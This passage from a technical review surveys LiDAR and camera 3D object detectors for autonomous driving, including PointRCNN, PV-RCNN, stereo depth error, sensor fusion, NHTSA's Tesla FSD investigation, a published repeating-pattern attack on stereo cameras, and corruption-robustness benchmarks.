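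PointRCNN then converts the points to the proposal's coordinates, with the origin at the centre of the box and the first axis along its heading. For example, if a proposal is 20 m ahead of the sensor and 5 m to the left, turned 30° to the left, a point 21 m ahead and 6 m to the left is offset from the centre by 1 m along each of the sensor's axes. In the proposal's coordinates, the point is 1.37 m in front of the centre and 0.37 m to its left. The same spot on a car 40 m away would have the same coordinates, so the network can learn the shape of a car once instead of at every position and angle. Because the conversion also removes the car's distance from the sensor, and distant cars have fewer points, PointRCNN adds each point's distance from the sensor as a feature.

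A small PointNet++ then outputs a confidence score and a correction, again using bins. The correction can move the centre by up to 1.5 m in each horizontal direction and turn the box by up to 45°.

Shi, Wang and Li removed parts of this stage one at a time and measured AP for cars of moderate difficulty on KITTI's validation set. The full version scored 77.67.

| Change to the second stage | AP |
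|---|---|
| Without the change of coordinates | 13.68 |
| Without the features from stage one | 74.96 |
| Without the extra 1 m around the box | 75.68 |
| Without the object/background labels | 76.64 |
| Without the distance from the sensor | 76.79 |

The margin around the box mattered most for hard cars, which are often partly hidden or far away. Removing it lowered their AP from 76.30 to 68.92. A 2 m margin did worse than a 1 m margin because it included points from neighbouring objects. Ground-truth sampling, the pasting method from SECOND, raised the full version's AP from 77.67 to 78.63.

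### What the second stage cannot repair

The second stage of a two-stage detector can give a false proposal a low score, but it can't recover an object that the first stage missed, because it only examines the boxes it receives. If PointRCNN's first stage labels all of a car's points as background, no proposal covers the car and the detector misses it.

Shi, Wang and Li measured how many cars of moderate difficulty had a proposal with an IoU of at least 0.5. With 100 proposals per scan, 96.79% did, so about 3% were probably lost at the proposal stage. With 300 proposals, 98.21% did, so the limit of 100 accounts for less than half of those losses.

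Only 74.81% of the cars had a proposal that already met KITTI's overlap threshold of 0.7. If the second stage had left the proposals unchanged, the detector could have reached at most 8 of the 11 recall levels then in use, which would have limited AP to 72.7. The actual AP was 77.67, so the second stage must have brought some inaccurate boxes above the threshold.

The risk of a miss grows with distance, because fewer points are left to propose a box.

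### Scores on KITTI

On KITTI's test set, PointRCNN had an AP of 75.76 for cars of moderate difficulty, against 73.66 for SECOND and 65.11 for VoxelNet. It also led for cyclists, with 59.60 against SECOND's 53.85. For pedestrians it scored 41.78, behind SECOND at 42.56 and F-PointNet, which also uses camera images, at 44.89.

Shi, Wang and Li attribute the pedestrian result to pedestrians' small size, since a camera captures more detail of them than a sparse point cloud does. That may explain F-PointNet's lead over PointRCNN, but SECOND and PointPillars (43.53) also did better using LiDAR alone.

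PointRCNN's lead over SECOND for cars is less certain than its validation results suggest. For hard cars, it led by 8.28 points on the validation set but only 2.12 on the test set. *Voxel R-CNN* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2020) later listed SECOND at 78.62 for moderate cars on the validation set, up from 76.48 in PointRCNN's comparison and almost equal to PointRCNN's 78.63. The higher figure probably comes from a better-trained version of SECOND.

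### PV-RCNN: a grid to find objects, points to refine them

*PV-RCNN* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2019) combined the two approaches, using a sparse convolutional network like SECOND's to propose boxes and a point-based second stage to refine them. The grid-based network was much better at proposing boxes than PointRCNN. On the validation set, 85.5% of cars of moderate difficulty had a proposal with an IoU of at least 0.7, against 74.8% for PointRCNN.

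For the second stage, PV-RCNN picks 2,048 keypoints from the scan by farthest point sampling. Each keypoint gathers features from the voxels around it at four levels of the grid network, from the raw points nearby and from the overhead map. A small network estimates whether each keypoint lies on an object and gives background keypoints less weight. PV-RCNN then places a grid of 6 × 6 × 6 positions in each proposal, and each position collects features from keypoints up to 1.6 m away, including some outside the box.

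On the validation set, the proposals alone scored 80.87 for moderate cars, and the full detector scored 84.83. The raw points contributed little of that gain. Keypoints with features from raw points alone scored 81.98, while those with features from the deeper grid levels and the overhead map scored about 84.7. Adding the raw points and shallower levels raised that by only 0.1. These scores and the test scores below use 40 recall levels.

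PV-RCNN is slow, partly because it has to find the voxels around every keypoint. Deng and colleagues timed it at 99 ms per scan, half of which was spent passing features from voxels to keypoints. Their detector, Voxel R-CNN, has no keypoints, and its second stage takes features directly from the voxels inside each proposal.

| Detector | Works on | Car AP, moderate | Scans per second |
|---|---|---|---|
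| SECOND | voxels | 72.55 | 30.4 |
| PointPillars | pillars | 74.31 | 42.4 |
| PointRCNN | points | 75.64 | 10.0 |
| 3DSSD | points | 79.57 | 26.3 |
| PV-RCNN | voxels and points | 81.43 | 8.9 |
| Voxel R-CNN | voxels | 81.62 | 25.2 |

These are KITTI test scores as Deng and colleagues list them. Speed depends on hardware and code, so only large differences in speed mean much. Voxel R-CNN matched PV-RCNN's accuracy at almost three times the speed.

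Deng and colleagues conclude that a detector does not need the exact positions of the points. Their voxels were only 5 cm wide and 10 cm high, far smaller than VoxelNet's, so their result shows that a fine grid is enough but is weaker evidence about a coarse one. A second stage with access to 3D structure did matter. Adding one to their single-stage baseline raised AP from 77.99 to 84.21, while adding a second stage that used only the overhead map to SECOND raised its AP by just 0.6.

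### Why grids took over

The main reason is that finding neighbours takes a lot of computation. In a grid, a program finds the cells next to a given cell by changing its indices by 1. Points have no grid indices, so a simple search compares each centre with every point. Choosing 4,096 centres from 16,384 points takes about 67 million distance calculations, and grouping the points takes about as many again for each radius. Choosing a quarter of the 177,000 points in an average Waymo frame would take 7.8 billion.

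A detector can avoid this by keeping fewer points, but then it loses distant objects. If it picked 16,384 points at random from a Waymo frame, a car with 43 points would be left with about four.

Results on larger datasets fit this explanation. *3DSSD* (2020) reports that all two-stage point-based detectors did worse than voxel-based ones on nuScenes because they ran out of graphics memory. 3DSSD is a faster, single-stage point-based detector, but it also uses a grid to thin nuScenes scans, keeping one random point from each 10 cm voxel.

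*PARTNER* (2023) reports scores on ONCE, a dataset with a million LiDAR scans. PointRCNN scored 52.09 AP for vehicles, 29.84 for cyclists and 4.28 for pedestrians, while CenterPoint scored 66.79, 63.45 and 49.90. For vehicles more than 50 m away, PointRCNN scored 16.81 and CenterPoint 43.39. PV-RCNN did best on those vehicles, with 58.64, but its pedestrian score of 23.50 was less than half of CenterPoint's.

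### Where point features survive

Variants of PV-RCNN were the top LiDAR-only entries in Waymo's 2020 challenges, according to *PV-RCNN* (2020). Its successor, PV-RCNN++, replaced the step that gathers neighbouring features with a cheaper one. *Collective PV-RCNN* (2023) puts the gain in speed at about three times, and *A Survey of Robust 3D Object Detection Methods in Point Clouds* (2022) reports 4% more mAP on Waymo. (An unrelated detector has the same name. *PV-RCNN++* (2022) describes a version that first separates objects from background, so that more of its keypoints land on objects.)

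Newer detectors mostly start from a grid. Bragato, Neri and colleagues (*Teleoperated Driving*, 2025) note that several recent leading designs extend networks like those of SECOND and PointPillars, and that PV-RCNN's tens of millions of parameters make it hard to run in real time. Newer detectors that still learn from individual points mainly do so within grid cells, as VoxelNet and STELLAR do, though PointLAM is an exception.

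PointRCNN is still used as a test case. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) chose it to represent point-based detectors, alongside SECOND for voxel-based ones. They narrowed PointRCNN's layers, reduced the number of points and neighbours it processes, and trained it on both clean and artificially corrupted scans. The modified model had 19.8% lower latency and used 53.9% less graphics memory than the original, and its AP for moderate-difficulty cars in corrupted KITTI scans was 3.32 points higher.

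## LiDAR and camera detectors compared

A LiDAR measures the distance to every point in its scan. A camera records only the colour and brightness of the light from each direction, so a camera-based 3D detector has to estimate distance from the picture. In 2017 Zhou and Tuzel wrote that the accuracy of these depth estimates limits image-based 3D detection. This limit is partly geometric and becomes more severe with distance.

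### Depth from one image

The size of an object in an image depends on both its real size and its distance:

height in the image = focal length × real height / distance

KITTI's cameras have a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a car 1.5 m high and 30 m away is 36 pixels high in the image. A van 2 m high and 40 m away is also 36 pixels high. A detector with one camera has to tell them apart using what it learned in training, such as the usual height of cars. If a car is 10% taller than the learned height, the detector will place it 9% too close, an error of 2.7 m at 30 m.

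An error of that size is too large for KITTI's scoring, which requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars. If a car 3.9 m long faces straight away from the camera and the predicted box is correct except for its distance, the IoU falls below 0.7 once the distance error exceeds about 0.69 m.

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) names M3D-RPN as one of the first anchor-based single-camera detectors and CenterNet as the first single-stage one without anchors. Much of the later work on CenterNet's design has focused on improving depth estimates.

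### Depth from two images

A stereo pair is two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears at noticeably different horizontal positions in the two images, and a distant one at almost the same position. The difference, in pixels, is the disparity, and similar triangles give the depth:

depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

The baseline is the distance between the cameras, 0.54 m on KITTI's car, so focal length × baseline is about 389. A car has a disparity of 39 pixels at 10 m and only 7.8 pixels at 50 m. To find the effect of a small mistake in the disparity, differentiate the formula:

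depth error ≈ (focal length × baseline / disparity²) × disparity error

Replacing the disparity with focal length × baseline / depth gives

depth error ≈ depth² / (focal length × baseline) × disparity error

With KITTI's cameras, a disparity error of one pixel shifts an object's estimated distance by about 0.26 m at 10 m and 6.4 m at 50 m. The 6.4 m figure is a slightly rough approximation. An exact calculation puts a car that is 50 m away at 57 m if the disparity is one pixel too small, and at 44 m if it is one pixel too large.

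A one-pixel disparity error produces a depth error equal to KITTI's 0.69 m tolerance at about 16 m. Good matching algorithms are more accurate, but even a quarter-pixel error reaches the tolerance at 33 m. KITTI's LiDAR is accurate to 2 cm, and to match that at 50 m, a stereo pair would need disparity accurate to about a three-hundredth of a pixel. A wider baseline would reduce the depth error proportionally, but the width of a car limits the baseline to less than 2 m.

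Early camera detectors scored far below the LiDAR detector VoxelNet. Zhou and Tuzel compared them on KITTI's validation set, where AP for cars of moderate difficulty was 2.31 for Mono3D, which uses one image, 5.07 for 3DOP, which uses a stereo pair, and 65.46 for VoxelNet. The camera detectors still scored poorly when boxes were compared from above, ignoring height. Mono3D scored 5.19 and 3DOP 9.49, against 84.81 for VoxelNet, so the camera detectors were putting their boxes in the wrong place on the road.

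### Several cameras and one map

Most self-driving cars have cameras facing in all directions, and modern camera detectors combine their images into a single map of the scene from above. Lift-Splat-Shoot, published in 2020, estimates the probability of each of several dozen distances for every pixel, and spreads the pixel's features along its line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. If 20 m has a probability of 0.7 and 21 m has 0.3, the map cell at 20 m receives 70% of the pixel's features.

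BEVFormer (2022) works in the opposite direction. For each cell of the map, it calculates where that cell would appear in the images at several heights and collects the features there. It also reuses the map from a moment earlier. But cells on the same line of sight collect features from nearly the same pixels, so the network still has to learn which of them contains the car. According to *Multi-View In-Cabin Monitoring System for Public Transport Vehicles* (2026), combining several views reduces the ambiguity and often brings camera detectors closer to LiDAR ones.

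Many later designs skip the full map and start with a set of candidate objects, looking up each one in the images. According to *Horizon3D* (2026), Far3D (2023) gets its candidates for distant objects from an ordinary 2D detector.

Earlier frames can help a camera detector estimate depth because a moving camera sees the scene from two places, like a stereo pair. A car at 20 m/s moves 2 m in a tenth of a second, almost four times the baseline of KITTI's stereo cameras. But driving forward causes very little sideways shift in the image for objects straight ahead, which the car is about to reach.

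### How much of the gap remains

Far3D still has the best camera-only detection score on nuScenes listed in OpenCodePapers' *3d-object-detection-on-nuscenes-camera-only*. The table shows its test-set score alongside those of a newer camera detector, *CAM3DNet* (2026), the LiDAR detector UniMamba, and *SARFusion* (2026), which uses both sensors.

| Detector | Year | Sensors | mAP | Detection score |
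|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM3DNet | 2026 | cameras | 57.1 | 64.1 |
| Far3D | 2023 | cameras | – | 68.7 |
| UniMamba | 2025 | LiDAR | 70.2 | 74.0 |
| SARFusion | 2026 | cameras and LiDAR | 72.5 | 74.4 |

UniMamba's detection score is 5.3 points higher than Far3D's and 9.9 points higher than CAM3DNet's. Its mAP is 13.1 points higher than CAM3DNet's. When Far3D and CAM3DNet use the same small image network, CAM3DNet's mAP is 1.4 points higher on the validation set, so Far3D's higher test score probably comes from a larger image network.

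Some fused detectors score higher. EA-LSS leads HyperAI's *3D Object Detection On Nuscenes* with an mAP of 77 and a detection score of 78, but several of the top entries there combine the outputs of multiple models, which would be slow in a car. BEVFusion, for example, has an mAP of 75 when multiple models are combined, while *CLOCs-R* (2026) gives 70.2 for a single model.

The gap between LiDAR and camera detectors has shrunk a lot since 2017, but it looks smaller on nuScenes than it would on KITTI. A 3 m error fails on KITTI but still gets partial credit on nuScenes. nuScenes also scores cars only out to 50 m and pedestrians out to 40 m, and camera depth error grows much larger beyond those ranges. At 100 m, one pixel of disparity on KITTI's cameras corresponds to about 26 m of depth.

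LiDAR also has a problem at long range, because distant objects return few points. At 50 m, the rear of a car returns about 43 points and covers about 560 pixels in KITTI's images. At 100 m, it returns about 11 points and covers about 140 pixels. A camera is therefore often better for detecting a distant object, while LiDAR is better for locating it.

*FOMO-3D* (2026) added camera proposals to a LiDAR detector and tested it on highway scenes reaching 230 m. The proposals helped it find rare and distant objects, and for rare classes the gains over LiDAR alone grew with distance. A rival method that placed objects using depth estimated from a single image got worse at long range because the depth errors were larger. LiDAR, camera and fused detectors also struggled at long range and high speed on *TruckDrive* (2026), a highway dataset with labels beyond 250 m, even after training on it.

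### What each sensor adds

Researchers combine cameras and LiDAR at three stages. Early fusion attaches image information to the LiDAR points, for example by labelling each point with the class of the pixel it falls on. According to the summary in *CLOCs-R*, this "painting" raised the mAP of an improved PointPillars from 40.1 to 46.4 on nuScenes, but it can only help with objects that already have LiDAR points. Mid-level fusion merges features inside the network. BEVFusion, for example, merges them on a shared overhead map, where errors in the camera's depth estimates leave the two sets of features slightly misaligned.

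Late fusion compares the finished detections of a LiDAR detector and a camera detector. CLOCs, a method from 2020, uses the camera detector's 2D boxes to correct the confidence of the LiDAR detector's 3D boxes. It raised SECOND's AP for cars of moderate difficulty on KITTI by 5.90 points, with the largest gains at 40 to 50 m. It can't recover a car that the LiDAR detector did not propose.

A simpler test suggests that much of the camera's contribution comes from recognizing objects. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes a rule that keeps CenterPoint's confidence in a box if an image model finds an object of the same class there, and lowers it by 15% or 40% if not. The rule needs no training, and it raised CenterPoint's mAP on nuScenes from 59.6 to 63.0, a gain nearly half as large as the 7.4 points that a trained fusion method added. Changing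 how precisely the box and the image region had to line up made almost no difference.

LiDAR measures reflectance at a single laser wavelength, which is enough to pick out lane markings but not to tell a red traffic light from a green one or to read most signs. Every self-driving car therefore needs cameras, and the industry disagrees about whether the cars also need LiDAR or radar.

LiDAR's strongest technical advantage over cameras is that it supplies its own light, so it works at night. In the dark, a camera depends on headlights and street lamps, and low sun or oncoming headlights can overexpose part of the image until it contains no detail. The advantage is less clear in fog and snow, which scatter laser light too.

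A fused detector does not automatically match the better of its two sensors. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five fused detectors on nuScenes data with simulated darkness, overexposure, fog, missing cameras, lost LiDAR beams and other faults. CMT held up best. Its training sometimes leaves out one sensor entirely, so it learns to work without it. SparseFusion, which runs separate LiDAR and camera branches, came second. TransFusion did badly with any damage to the LiDAR data, because it picks its candidate objects from the point cloud alone. All of these faults were synthetic, so the ranking is better evidence about the designs than about how they would perform on a real night drive.

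Fusion also needs the LiDAR and camera to be carefully aligned. A 1° error misplaces an object 50 m away by 0.87 m, more than the width of a pedestrian. Beemelmanns and colleagues found BEVFusion particularly sensitive to misalignment.

Cameras are also cheaper, which matters more for a consumer car than for a taxi that works all day.

### Patterns that mislead stereo cameras

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed in *Illusion of Depth* that simple repeating patterns can change the depth a stereo camera pair measures, without any laser. To find the disparity, the software matches each patch in one image to the most similar patch in the other. On a repeating pattern, several patches match about equally well, and the software may choose the wrong one.

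On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than they were. Two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that fuses stereo with LiDAR were also vulnerable. In a test with a real vehicle, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving software framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

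The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the driving test, in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle at a controlled site. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says the same error can happen without an attacker, for example with the evenly spaced bars of a fence.

Existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose suppressing depth estimates when several candidate matches have nearly equal similarity scores, a sign that the match is ambiguous. The attack changes the apparent distance of a real object instead of creating or removing one, but a car that appears 20 m too far away can be as dangerous as one that the detector misses. The experiments were on stereo depth, so it isn't clear how much the results apply to detectors like BEVFormer,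 which learn depth mainly from image content.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla sells the best-known camera-only system. In May 2021 it announced it would drop the forward radar from the Model 3 and Model Y, and it removed the ultrasonic parking sensors the following year. Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, radar, LiDAR and a map of the streets they drive on.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that cars don't need LiDAR because human drivers don't. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes him as saying, "People don't shoot lasers out of their eyes to drive," and he also says that vision and AI alone will end up safer and cheaper. Human drivers do show that driving by sight is possible. They are weaker evidence against LiDAR, because people also crash in fog and low sun, and self-driving cars are supposed to do better.

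In his other argument, from 2021, Musk asked which sensor the car should believe when radar and vision conflict, and concluded that Tesla should put its effort into vision. Such conflicts are a real difficulty. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it gets the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both agree, it misses every obstacle that either one misses.

Waymo's approach relies on redundancy. If cameras and LiDAR each missed one car in a thousand for unrelated reasons, both would miss the same car only once in a million. The true rate would be higher, because distant or half-hidden cars are hard for both to detect. But sun glare blinds a camera and barely affects LiDAR, so redundancy works well against glare.

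According to Kuai Keji (2026), a Chinese technology site summarising American reporting, Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them. Musk later conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

### What US regulators have found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software since October 2024. FSD steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. The first stage of the investigation began with four crashes in poor visibility and ended in March 2026 with nine crashes, one of them fatal.

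NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

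Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it estimates covers 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

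In a letter of July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked for everything related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over earlier. NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of vision-only driving. It also asked how far the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and for evidence on "direct photon counting", a method of processing camera data that Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the problem of glare.

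The answers were due on August 12, but Tesla asked for more time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight of the questions, including the ones on the radar document and photon counting. As of early December, there seems to be no public outcome.

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD fails to notice when its cameras are impaired and to warn the driver, which is a narrower question than which sensors a car needs. Tesla could in principle fix the alleged defect without adding a sensor. The nine crashes don't give a crash rate without a mileage figure, and NHTSA has not compared FSD with cars that carry LiDAR. The findings are still evidence against the claim that cameras and better software have already solved the problems of glare and dust.

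## Occluded objects and missing returns

A LiDAR gets returns only from the sides of an object that face it, so detectors work from partial objects. A parked van in the way, dark paint or a failed laser removes more of the returns, and scores fall as the missing part grows.

### What occlusion costs on KITTI

KITTI's easy level covers objects that are fully visible, at least 40 pixels high and at most 15% truncated (cut off by the edge of the image). The moderate level also includes partly hidden objects and lowers the minimum height to 25 pixels. The hard level has the same minimum height but includes objects that are largely hidden or up to half outside the image.

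VoxelNet's validation AP for cars on KITTI was 81.97 at the easy level, 65.46 at moderate and 62.85 at hard. Distance explains part of this drop. The easy level requires objects to be at least 40 pixels tall in the image, and the other two require 25. A car 1.5 m high reaches those limits at 27 m and 43 m, so the easy level leaves out most distant cars as well as hidden ones. Moderate and hard have the same height limit, so the 2.6-point drop between them comes from occlusion and truncation alone. This drop understates their effect, because each level also includes all the objects from the easier ones, and the more visible cars raise the hard score.

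Later detectors have narrowed the gap between easy and hard cars. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists Voxel R-CNN at 92.38 for easy cars and 82.86 for hard ones on the validation set. The paper's own detector, RoboDistill, which fuses LiDAR with camera images, scored 93.55 and 85.44. Its gap was wider on the test set, where it scored 92.52 and 81.21.

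### Half-hidden cars and distant cars

Point counts fall with the square of the distance, so blocking half of a car removes as many points as moving it 1.4 times farther away. The rear of a car at 35 m returns about 43 points when half of it is blocked, the same as a fully visible rear at 50 m.

The two clusters differ in shape because the distant car's points spread over its full width and the hidden car's cover only 0.9 m. But the detector has only a few dozen points to tell them apart, and a grid does not record why a cell is empty. VoxelNet treats a cell as empty both when a laser pulse passed through it and hit something beyond, so the cell is probably free space, and when the cell lies behind a van and may contain the rest of a car.

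*Behind the Curtain* (Xu, Zhong and Neumann, 2021) introduces BtcDet, a detector that identifies the regions the laser could not reach and predicts the probability that each cell there contains part of an object. It then uses these probabilities to propose and refine boxes. Training requires complete object shapes, which no single scan contains, so the researchers approximated them by mirroring each object's points and borrowing points from similar objects.

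Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, compared BtcDet with seven other detectors on KITTI. BtcDet had the highest AP for cars, averaged over the three difficulty levels, with 87.32 against 86.77 for PV-RCNN and 83.67 for SECOND. But when they corrupted the scans, BtcDet lost 12.21 AP points on average, more than any other detector. Displaced or false points may lead it to predict shapes that are not there. Even on uncorrupted scans, the 2026 completion method by Wang and colleagues barely improved car detection.

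A detector that identifies a mostly hidden car from a few points may also identify a car from a few false points, and the first spoofing attacks on detectors exploited this.

### How the corruption benchmarks work

Recordings from faulty sensors are rare, so researchers corrupt ordinary validation scans with software and use them to test detectors trained on clean scans. Besides Li and colleagues' benchmark, the main ones are those in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) and *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), and MultiCorrupt (Beemelmanns and colleagues), which tests sensor-fusion detectors.

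| Benchmark | Data | Corruptions | Severities | Detectors tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | KITTI | 25 | 5, plus clean | 8 LiDAR |
| Dong and colleagues | KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo | 27 | 5 | 24 LiDAR, camera and fused |
| Kong and colleagues | KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo | 8 | 3 | 5 to 7 LiDAR per dataset |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues | nuScenes | 10 | 3 | 5 fused |

Li and colleagues report that their benchmark has 1,122,150 examples (7,481 scenes × 25 corruptions × 6 severities). Severity 0 is the clean scan, so only 935,125 of the examples are corrupted. Thirteen of the corruptions affect the whole scene, and twelve affect only the points on objects. The non-weather corruptions delete points, shift them at random, add new ones, or move and bend the objects.

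Dong and colleagues added faults that come from driving. They simulated errors in correcting for the car's own movement by slightly and randomly changing its recorded position and heading. They also shifted the points on fast-moving objects, disturbed the calibration between LiDAR and camera, and paired current data from one sensor with slightly older data from the other. KITTI lacks the information needed for three of the 27 corruptions, so they applied only 24 to it.

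Two of Kong and colleagues' corruptions remove returns on a larger scale. "Incomplete echo" deletes 75% to 95% of the points on vehicles and bicycles, as dark paint might. "Cross-sensor" removes whole beams and then half of the remaining points, to imitate a lower-resolution LiDAR. Kong and colleagues call their corrupted datasets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues use the same names for datasets with different scans, so the scores are not comparable.

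### Scattered gaps and concentrated gaps

The effect of missing points on detection accuracy depends heavily on where they are missing. In Li and colleagues' tests, AP for cars fell by 0.73 points after deleting points at random across the scan, 3.17 after deleting whole layers, 14.44 after thinning out local patches of the scene, and 15.47 after cutting pieces out of the objects. At the highest severity, thinning out local patches lowered AP by 35.82 points.

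These corruptions do not delete equal numbers of points, so the comparison is rough. MultiCorrupt allows a better one. Beemelmanns and colleagues deleted 70% to 90% of the points at random, and the five fused detectors kept between 85% and 93% of their nuScenes detection score. Cutting the LiDAR from 32 beams to 16, 8 or 4 removes 50% to 88% of the points if the beams contribute equally, yet the detectors kept only 63% to 79%. Random thinning leaves some points on most objects, while a missing beam leaves a gap across the whole scene. At 50 m, only one or two of the 32 beams strike a car, so a detector can miss the car if those beams are removed.

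*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) tested how BEVFusion performs as LiDAR points are randomly removed. With LiDAR alone, it performed fairly well until about 60% of the points were gone and much worse beyond 70%. Adding clean camera images made it more resilient. Random deletion is a poor simulation of occlusion by an object such as a parked van, which removes nearly all the returns from one part of the scene.

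### Motion errors, narrow views and misalignment

The most damaging faults in Dong and colleagues' nuScenes tests left most objects with no points or with points in the wrong place. The table shows mAP, averaged over the five severities, for the LiDAR-only CenterPoint and three fused detectors. FUTR3D, like TransFusion, starts from candidate objects and collects features for each one.

| Fault | CenterPoint | FUTR3D | TransFusion | BEVFusion |
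|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.28 | 64.17 | 66.38 | 68.45 |
| Lower point density | 58.60 | 63.72 | 65.77 | 67.79 |
| Points cut out of each object | 48.36 | 61.85 | 63.33 | 63.41 |
| Moving objects shifted | 44.30 | 45.43 | 51.01 | 51.63 |
| LiDAR's field of view narrowed | 20.84 | 26.32 | 24.63 | 27.17 |
| Errors in the car's own motion | 11.02 | 31.87 | 9.01 | 27.57 |
| One sensor's data delayed | – | 51.43 | 43.65 | 49.02 |
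| LiDAR and camera misaligned | – | 63.77 | 66.22 | 68.39 |

A LiDAR-only detector cannot find objects outside a narrowed field of view, so CenterPoint's low score there is expected. The fused detectors should have done better, because their cameras still covered the full 360 degrees. But BEVFusion with the narrowed LiDAR view scored lower than BEVFormer, which uses only cameras and scored 41.65 on the same dataset.

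Fusing LiDAR with camera images seems to help a lot when LiDAR points are missing from individual objects. CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, lost 10.9 points of accuracy to this fault, and the fused detectors lost between 2.3 and 5.0. But Dong and colleagues left the images intact, so the cameras still recorded the whole car. A van in front of a car would usually hide the same part of it from both sensors. The result is therefore better evidence about dark paint than about occlusion, because dark paint can absorb the laser pulse while leaving the car visible to cameras.

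Misalignment had almost no effect in this test, but on KITTI it cut the AP of Focals Conv, another fused detector, from 85.88 to 43.01. MultiCorrupt (Beemelmanns et al.) rotated the sensors relative to each other by 1° to 3° in some of the frames, and BEVFusion kept only 70.5% of its detection score. Differences in the size of the simulated error, along with KITTI's stricter matching, probably explain much of the disagreement.

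### Grid and point detectors under the same damage

Dong and colleagues report directly comparable KITTI scores for five detectors, measured as average precision (AP) on cars of moderate difficulty. SECOND uses a grid, PointRCNN and 3DSSD use points, PV-RCNN uses both, and Focals Conv adds camera data.

| Fault | SECOND | PointRCNN | 3DSSD | PV-RCNN | Focals Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.59 | 80.57 | 80.03 | 84.39 | 85.88 |
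| Lower point density | 80.18 | 80.35 | 77.65 | 82.79 | 84.95 |
| Areas cut out of the scene | 73.59 | 73.94 | 73.05 | 76.09 | 78.06 |
| Points cut out of each object | 68.29 | 67.94 | 73.22 | 72.29 | 76.64 |
| Crosstalk from other LiDARs | 80.24 | 71.53 | 46.49 | 82.34 | 85.82 |
| Random errors in all points | 64.90 | 61.20 | 59.14 | 65.11 | 82.14 |
| Moving objects shifted | 52.69 | 50.54 | 52.47 | 54.60 | 49.14 |

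Missing points affect grid and point detectors about equally, but stray points hurt point detectors much more. Crosstalk, which moves a small share of the points far from their true positions, lowered the score of the grid detector SECOND by 1.35 points, and those of the point detectors PointRCNN and 3DSSD by 9.04 and 33.54. This is probably because farthest point sampling selects stray points in place of points on real objects.

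PointRCNN also lost more accuracy than SECOND in the other benchmarks' noise tests. When Li and colleagues scattered extra points through the scene, PointRCNN's score fell by 6.49 points and SECOND's by 2.41. In Kong and colleagues' crosstalk test on KITTI, PointRCNN kept 93.5% of its clean score and SECOND 98.1%. PointRCNN did better in their cross-sensor test, which removes most of the points, keeping 77.9% against SECOND's 70.1%. Kong and colleagues suggest that point detectors cope with missing points because they already thin out the cloud and pool neighbouring points.

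Benchmark results conflict on which detectors are most robust overall, partly because each benchmark uses a different mix of corruptions. Li and colleagues concluded that voxel detectors are generally more robust, but Dong and colleagues found no clear difference. In Kong and colleagues' KITTI tests, PointRCNN kept the largest share of its score, 83.5%, just ahead of SECOND's 82.9%. All three benchmarks' averages include weather, which causes some of the largest losses.

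Fusion helped most with random errors in the LiDAR points, which lowered Focals Conv's score by less than 4 points and the LiDAR detectors' scores by 16 to 21. It did not help when the fault affected both sensors. In Dong and colleagues' moving-object test, which shifts the points and blurs the images, Focals Conv scored lower than all four LiDAR detectors in the table.

### Whether clean accuracy predicts robustness

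Li and colleagues found that more accurate detectors tended to be less robust, while Dong and colleagues found that robustness largely follows clean accuracy. The findings are compatible because Li and colleagues measured how many points of AP a detector lost, while Dong and colleagues emphasized how many it had left. Subtracting Li and colleagues' average losses from the detectors' clean scores leaves BtcDet with 75.1, SECOND with 73.3 and PointRCNN with 71.2. BtcDet lost the most but still scored higher than the other two. The four detectors with the best clean scores were also the best four on damaged scans, although BtcDet dropped from first to fourth among them.

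Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on corrupted scans less well when detectors have similar clean scores. PointRCNN and 3DSSD were half a point apart on Dong and colleagues' clean KITTI scans and 7.2 points apart on the damaged ones. The clean ranking can also reverse under a particular fault. On nuScenes, Kong and colleagues measured a clean detection score of 50.31 for their best version of CenterPoint and 43.33 for PointPillars, but PointPillars scored higher in the cross-sensor test, 25.00 to 23.38.

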